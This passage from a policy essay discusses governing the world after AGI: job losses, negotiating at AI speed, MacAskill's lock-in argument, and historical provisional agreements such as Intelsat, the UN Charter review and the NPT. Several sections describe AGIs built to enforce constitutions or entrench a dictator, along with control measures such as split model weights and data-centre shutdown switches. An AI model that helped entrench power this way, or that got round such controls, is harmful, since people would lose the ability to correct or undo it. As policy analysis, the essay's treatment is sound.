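Job losses are the condition most likely to recur after AGI. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects at least some years between the spread of human-level AI and superintelligence. During that time, AI agents could take over a large share of office work, and governments would become willing to consider drastic measures. But Leicht thinks the same turmoil would make good policy harder, and that responses could range from crackdowns on AI to welfare schemes that governments could not afford.

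The damage would also be unequal. Countries that depend on exporting digital services could lose whole industries if they had no access to the best AI. They would be in a position like Britain's in 1945, needing help from the one country able to give it. Their need would strengthen that country's bargaining position without giving it any reason to limit itself.

A serious accident would work differently because it could also persuade the leader. In the model above, it would raise both the expected risk and cost of racing. Zaidi and Dafoe think Hiroshima helped make radical plans for international control respectable. But those plans failed, and governments could easily blame an AI accident on one company's carelessness and carry on.

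Neither job losses nor an accident would reliably make people tired of war. War-weariness helped keep the United States from attacking the Soviet Union after 1945. Leicht fears that the disruption would make war more likely, since countries that were falling behind might strike before it was too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about the effects of growing wealth. People tend to spend more on safety as they get richer, so rapid growth might make governments cautious if it came before the worst dangers.

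### Drafting at the speed of AI

Urgency is the condition most likely to return. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The United Nations, the IMF, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union would all have appeared within eight months, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

People would not think or negotiate ten times faster just because technology advanced ten times faster, so a text could be out of date by the time anyone signed it. Delegates who took ten months, as the drafters of the UN Charter did, would see more than eight years' worth of new technology before they finished. Even the ten weeks that the Acheson committee took would bring almost two years' worth.

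AI could help by drafting clauses, checking them for loopholes and finding trades that human diplomats would miss. It would do less to speed up a vote in Congress or a leader's decision about whether to trust a rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to start designing new institutions before the intelligence explosion.

Leicht disagrees about what to prepare. He argues that detailed plans for governing superintelligence will mostly be misdirected because nobody knows enough about it yet. He would rather protect the institutions that will have to make the decisions, for example by preparing for job losses and improving governments' understanding of AI.

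The history of the UN Charter suggests that some rules drafted before AGI would still be usable afterward. Officials settled much of the Charter's structure, including who would sit on the Security Council and how it would vote, before they knew that atomic bombs existed. Negotiators could similarly work out voting rules and inspectors' rights without knowing exactly what AI will be able to do. But this preparation would save time only if governments could reach an agreement. The Acheson committee had a detailed plan ready within months of Hiroshima, and it failed because the United States and the Soviet Union wanted different things.

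### A company or an autocracy in the lead

Governments made the settlements of the twentieth century and controlled the atomic bomb from the start, but private companies are developing AI. A company cannot sign a treaty, and its other promises depend on courts that can enforce them. If a company became powerful enough to dominate the world, it could ignore the courts. Other countries would therefore want promises from the company's government, but these would be reliable only while that government could control the company.

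A government that led in AGI could at least sign a settlement, but Ikenberry's theory gives other states less reason to trust an autocracy than a democracy. Both kinds of government had problems in the atomic negotiations. Stalin largely made Soviet atomic policy himself and left his diplomats little room to bargain. Truman chose Baruch mainly because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him, and soon regretted it.

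AGI might also weaken democracies' advantage in making believable promises. They have this advantage partly because voters, officials and soldiers can resist a leader who breaks a promise. Forethought warns that even a democratic country could become autocratic once its economy and army no longer need human labour. If that happened in the United States, promises it makes today would have to bind a very different government.

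MacAskill and Moorhouse apply their argument about timing here too. Almost everyone in the United States would probably agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clearer who might gain that power through AI, those people will have more reason to oppose limits on it.

America's allies could have more to bargain with than they did in 1945. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan each control an important part of the chip supply chain, and Forethought expects chips to limit AI progress early in an intelligence explosion. New factories take years to build, so until the leading country can make everything itself, these countries could demand a share in decisions in return for continued supply.

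## How long a post-AGI settlement could last, and whether to make it provisional

America's allies might use their hold on chip supplies to win a say in decisions about AGI, but its value would depend on how long the arrangement lasted. The UN Charter has been in force for just over eighty years, a long time for an international agreement. Some people who study AI think a post-AGI settlement could last as long as civilisation.

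In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could weaken the forces that have ended past political arrangements, perhaps within decades. Rulers have always lost control of the future because they die, the next generation wants different things, and they can't set up institutions that will reliably carry out their wishes. Inventions, natural disasters and foreign rivals have overturned many arrangements that outlived their founders. Because AI could weaken all of these causes of change, MacAskill argues, past upheavals don't show that upheaval will continue.

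### What lock-in means

MacAskill takes his definition of *lock-in* from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and significantly less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having more than a trivial probability.

Suppose ten forms of world government are equally likely, and a treaty then leaves two of them with a 49 per cent chance each. This counts as lock-in, even though nobody knows which of the two will win. The form of government can also change after lock-in. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change a great deal over the centuries, but the range of likely futures could still be much narrower than before.

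"Notable" and "significantly" are matters of judgement, so there is no sharp line between lock-in and strong path dependence. They differ mainly in how long their effects last. Path dependence has kept Britain and France on the Security Council for eighty years, whereas MacAskill is interested in effects that last for a large part of civilisation's future.

### How an AI could enforce a constitution

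Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could keep an institution's goals fixed indefinitely. MacAskill summarises their argument for a world with one dominant power, which might be a country, a company or a coalition. That power would take four steps:

1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and makes enforcing that constitution the AGI's goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce the constitution. The AGI might run the country directly. Alternatively, every police and military robot might have to obey the constitution, consult the AGI in disputes, and prevent anyone from building robots that would not obey.
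3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time, to check that later versions have kept their goals as they learned and changed.

American judges have to work out what the framers meant. Under this scheme, as MacAskill puts it, judges interpreting a new constitution could bring its drafters back and ask them. That constitution could also include an amendment procedure, so the scheme doesn't require a society that never changes.

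A country that didn't dominate the world could still do this at home. Two countries could also use the same method to enforce a treaty. Each would build its police and military AIs to obey the treaty, and each would need to verify that the other had done so. Forethought considers this possible in principle, if researchers learn to read an AI's goals from its weights.

Such a treaty could solve the main problem with a bargain between the United States and China, which is that the winner of the race might not keep its promise to share. The loser would not have to rely on the winner's goodwill, because the winner's own robots would refuse to break the treaty. But the two sides would have to complete the checks before either had won, and the checks would have to cover everything, because one secret factory making robots that would not obey the treaty might be enough to defeat it.

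Other technologies could have similar effects without a constitution. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of it. A later dictator might not need surveillance, because the regime could design its citizens to support it.

Colonizing space could also fix the distribution of wealth. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first can keep them. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. An early rule about who may claim these places could therefore determine who gets nearly all the resources anyone will ever use.

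### Lock-in escape velocity

A world government could eventually gain permanent control even if that isn't possible at the start. Suppose its leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, and then use those 20 years to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

The table adds invented probabilities to this example. If the first term lasts 10 years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, five terms last 310 years in total and seven last 1,270.

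| Assumption | Chance of lasting 310 years | Chance of lasting 1,270 years | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every term is 10 years, with a 10 per cent risk of losing power in each | 4% | About 1 in 650,000 | 0 |
| Terms double in length, with a 10 per cent risk in each | 59% | 48% | 0 |
| Terms double in length, and the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each time | 82% | 81% | 81% |

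Doubling the terms makes a very long reign plausible, but a permanent one is impossible unless the leaders keep reducing the risk in each term, even as the terms get longer. A ruler with improving technology and no rivals might manage this, but one who keeps meeting new kinds of problems probably would not.

By this argument, the decisive moment could come before anyone can build an AI that enforces a constitution. MacAskill's example is the American Constitution, which has helped preserve some of its framers' liberal values for more than two centuries. If the United States led in superintelligence and built those values into AI-enforced institutions, the framers would have shaped the very long-run future without having any advanced technology.

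### Reasons to doubt it

Each technical step could fail. A constitution will have to be interpreted in situations its drafters never imagined, and an AGI that keeps learning may come to read it differently. Reloading the original AGI only partly solves this. After two hundred years, it would have to judge a world it knew nothing about, and if it studied that world first, its own goals might change. An AGI flexible enough to be useful might reinterpret its constitution, as the Security Council had done with the Charter's words "concurring votes" by 1946.

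Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" blog series relies on the claim that advanced AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky lists this possibility, known as lock-in, among the weakest parts of the series and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Rivals may also survive, and competition between states has been one of the main causes of political change. A country that had fixed its own constitution could still lose a war or fall behind economically. MacAskill replies that several powers could each become permanent if defence stayed easier than attack. But he accepts that the defender's advantage has always been temporary. Castles and trenches protected defenders until somebody found a way to overcome them. He argues that such inventions will stop once people have discovered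 every important technology, but nobody knows how far away that is.

A rule could also last without anyone being able to predict its effects. MacAskill says that long-lasting effects matter for present decisions only if they change how good we should expect the future to be. His case is much stronger on how long such effects might last than on whether they would be good or bad. Leaders who lived for thousands of years, for example, might cling to their mistakes or learn from them. Similarly, the governments that let national courts send questions to the European Court of Justice created a lasting rule whose effects they did not foresee.

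A world dictatorship would probably be worse than a world with several centres of power, because a dictator never has to listen to opposing views, and the people who become dictators are often unusually cruel. The effects of a particular voting formula or a rule about outer space are much harder to predict.

MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. If governments negotiating a settlement can't tell whether a rule will turn out well, they have more reason to avoid making it permanent.

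### Putting a date on the agreement

A *provisional agreement* expires or must be renegotiated by a stated date. Forethought suggests major new laws and institutions should need fresh approval after, for example, 20 years. MacAskill thinks this makes most sense where people don't yet know enough to decide well, as with the rights of AIs, the use of resources in space and the control of an AGI project.

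Thomas Jefferson told James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". He got the figure by using mortality tables to estimate how long it took for most of the adults alive at one time to die. His argument would need changing if AI led to medicine that let people live indefinitely, since the same people might still be in charge when each term ended.

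Choosing the period would also be difficult. If technology advanced ten times faster than before, a 20-year agreement would cover two centuries' worth of change. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. But whoever owned the most computers could then partly control the date, running more of them to bring it forward or leaving them idle to delay it.

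MacAskill has drafted a treaty of this kind in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It would create a project run by the United States and a group of allies, with the United States controlling 52 per cent of the votes. Members would have to agree on definitive arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought's reason for waiting is that people will be better at designing such an institution after more thought and with help from advanced AI. Three earlier agreements also set a date for reconsidering them, with very different results.

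### Intelsat: new terms, three years late

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States was far ahead in the technology and wanted a quick success in the space race with the Soviet Union. In August 1964 it signed interim agreements with its partners that gave it about 60 per cent of the votes and made an American company, Comsat, the manager of the system. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and in return for these terms the United States promised to negotiate new ones later. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), this promise was largely a concession to the Europeans.

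The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) set a timetable for replacing the interim arrangements. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on the options by 1 January 1969, and its report had to represent "all shades of opinion". The United States then had three months to call a conference. The members would try to have the new arrangements in force by 1 January 1970.

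The committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened in February 1969, but the negotiations took more than two years and the new agreements did not take effect until February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat over several years, and set out a procedure for approving separate regional systems.

The interim agreements had no expiry date and, under their final article, stayed in force until something replaced them. The United States could therefore have kept its majority for longer by refusing to agree to a replacement. Forethought reports that American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

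But the United States also needed its partners. It could not run a global network unless other countries built ground stations or allowed Americans to build them, and any member could leave at three months' notice. The Europeans still depended on American rockets, but they were developing their own rockets and satellites, which gave them something to offer in exchange. In 1971, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* described their demand that the United States launch their regional satellites if they gave up their own launcher.

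The United States was willing to promise a smaller role later because it expected to have less power by then and cared most about the early decisions. This was the most important factor, and it is where the parallel with AGI is weakest. Forethought accepts that the United States might not make the same trade over AGI if its lead were growing.

### The UN Charter review that never took place

At San Francisco in 1945, many small states disliked the veto, and the great powers offered them a chance to review the Charter later. Under Article 109, if no review conference had taken place by 1955, the question of calling one would automatically go on the General Assembly's agenda. That year, a simple majority of the Assembly, instead of the usual two-thirds, could call the conference with the votes of any seven members of the Security Council.

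Iraq's delegate, Fadhil al-Jamali, made a good argument for a conference. According to the United Nations record of the debate, he pointed out that governments had written the Charter in wartime without knowing what would follow. The American government also favoured a conference, but not before 1957, because 1956 was an election year.

In August 1955 the US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission at the United Nations* reported that support was lukewarm even among governments that wanted a conference. Other delegations kept asking what the United States proposed to change. Its one suggestion was to end the veto on admitting new members. Critics replied that this didn't require a conference, because if the Soviet Union would accept such an amendment, it would presumably also accept a majority vote on new members without an amendment.

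The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* gives more reasons for the reluctance. Governments expected the Soviet Union to refuse to ratify any change to the veto, and knew that the other permanent members could block amendments on economic and colonial questions. Most blamed the UN's weaknesses on its members' policies and saw little wrong with the Charter. Outside the Soviet bloc, Britain and France opposed the conference most strongly. Like many others, they preferred delay to an open refusal.

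British diplomats informally offered a draft resolution calling it desirable to hold a conference to review the UN Charter "at an appropriate time", according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission*. The Assembly adopted similar wording in November 1955 and set up a committee to consider the date. In 1959 most speakers in the committee thought the time was still not right, according to United Nations records, and some added that a review would be unacceptable while the People's Republic of China was kept out of its seat. The committee was still meeting twelve years after the Assembly's decision (United Nations, *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference*, 1967). A coalition began a new campaign in 2025 for the conference, which has still not taken place, according to the Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article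 109 UN Charter Review*.

The old terms stayed in force automatically under both the UN Charter and the Intelsat treaty, so this alone cannot explain why Intelsat's review succeeded and the Charter's did not. Article 109 of the Charter required only a decision about whether to hold a conference, while the Intelsat treaty gave a particular government a deadline for calling one. More importantly, the Security Council's permanent members didn't need anything from the countries that wanted change. They could have attended a conference and still refused to ratify the results.

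### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a term that became permanent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. It recognised five nuclear powers and barred its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, those members received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but Italy, West Germany and others did not want to renounce nuclear weapons for ever on those terms. They compromised on a term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide by majority vote whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

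The conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April and May 1995. Indonesia and several other countries proposed a series of 25-year periods, which would have kept some pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. The United States and its allies campaigned hard for indefinite extension, and more than a hundred governments sponsored a Canadian proposal for it. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

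The other members received promises in exchange. The conference agreed on stronger reviews every five years, a list of disarmament aims that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution supporting a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the Middle East. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never come into force. The Middle East zone does not exist either. Because the extension was permanent, disappointed countries could no longer threaten to withhold their votes at a later renewal.

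Most members without nuclear weapons had their own reason to keep the treaty, so it is too simple to say that the nuclear powers tricked them. They worried about their neighbours at least as much as about the five nuclear powers, and the treaty kept those neighbours from building a bomb. Their threat to let it lapse was never very convincing, because that would have hurt them too. The conference also had no power to rewrite the original bargain, only to decide how long to keep it.

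| Agreement | What would happen without a new decision | Why the terms did or did not change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | The interim terms would continue | The leader needed its partners and expected its lead to shrink | New terms in 1973 |
| UN Charter | The Charter would continue | The permanent members could reject any amendment | No conference |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Unclear, because the treaty assumed that a majority would choose an extension | Most members feared a lapse, and the conference could change only the treaty's length | Indefinite extension in 1995 |

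### Who gains from an expiry date

An expiry date helps whichever side expects to be stronger when the agreement ends. In the earlier illustration, states divided gains worth 100 in each of two periods, and the leader could either dominate or accept 40 each time. The table shows what the other states get if the agreement lapses after the first period and the leader then takes whatever it can.

| Others' total over both periods | Leader's possible share falls from 50 to 20 | Leader's possible share grows from 50 to 90 |
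|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 130 | 60 |
| Permanent agreement | 120 | 120 |
| Agreement that lapses after the first period | 140 | 70 |

If the leader is declining, the others do best with an agreement that lapses. The leader would then insist on more than 40 at the start, as the United States did over Intelsat. If the leader is growing stronger, a permanent agreement is worth 60 more to the others than no agreement, but one that lapses is worth only 10 more. A temporary promise to respect other countries' sovereignty would be of little use to them if it expired just as the leader became strong enough to ignore them.

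Weaker states would therefore have good reason to demand guarantees that never expire. MacAskill mentions that people who think their values are right may also want permanence, because they consider it reckless to leave an opening for a future fascist government. But people with terrible values can reason the same way, and an AI that enforced their constitution could make the result very hard to undo.

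One compromise is to make a few protections permanent, such as each country's survival and a minimum share of the benefits, and give everything else an expiry date. This fits MacAskill's advice to keep options open on questions people don't yet understand. But he also warns that even a worldwide commitment to a few minimal moral rules could gradually lead to much more extensive lock-in.

The temporary parts would still need a safeguard to prevent the strongest member from dictating the new terms. Forethought proposes that the founding members of the AGI project split the encrypted model weights among themselves, so that using them would require two-thirds to agree. Every founding government would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. These measures could give the other members influence at renewal, much as Intelsat's partners had, provided the United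 States had not secretly copied the weights or built another system.

The best date for renewal is also hard to choose. Waiting until after AGI would give negotiators better advice and more experience, which is why MacAskill's draft allows up to five years. But during those years the leading country might stop needing foreign chips, foreign researchers or anyone else's consent. If AGI arrived in 2030, the allies could have far more bargaining power in 2031 than in 2035.
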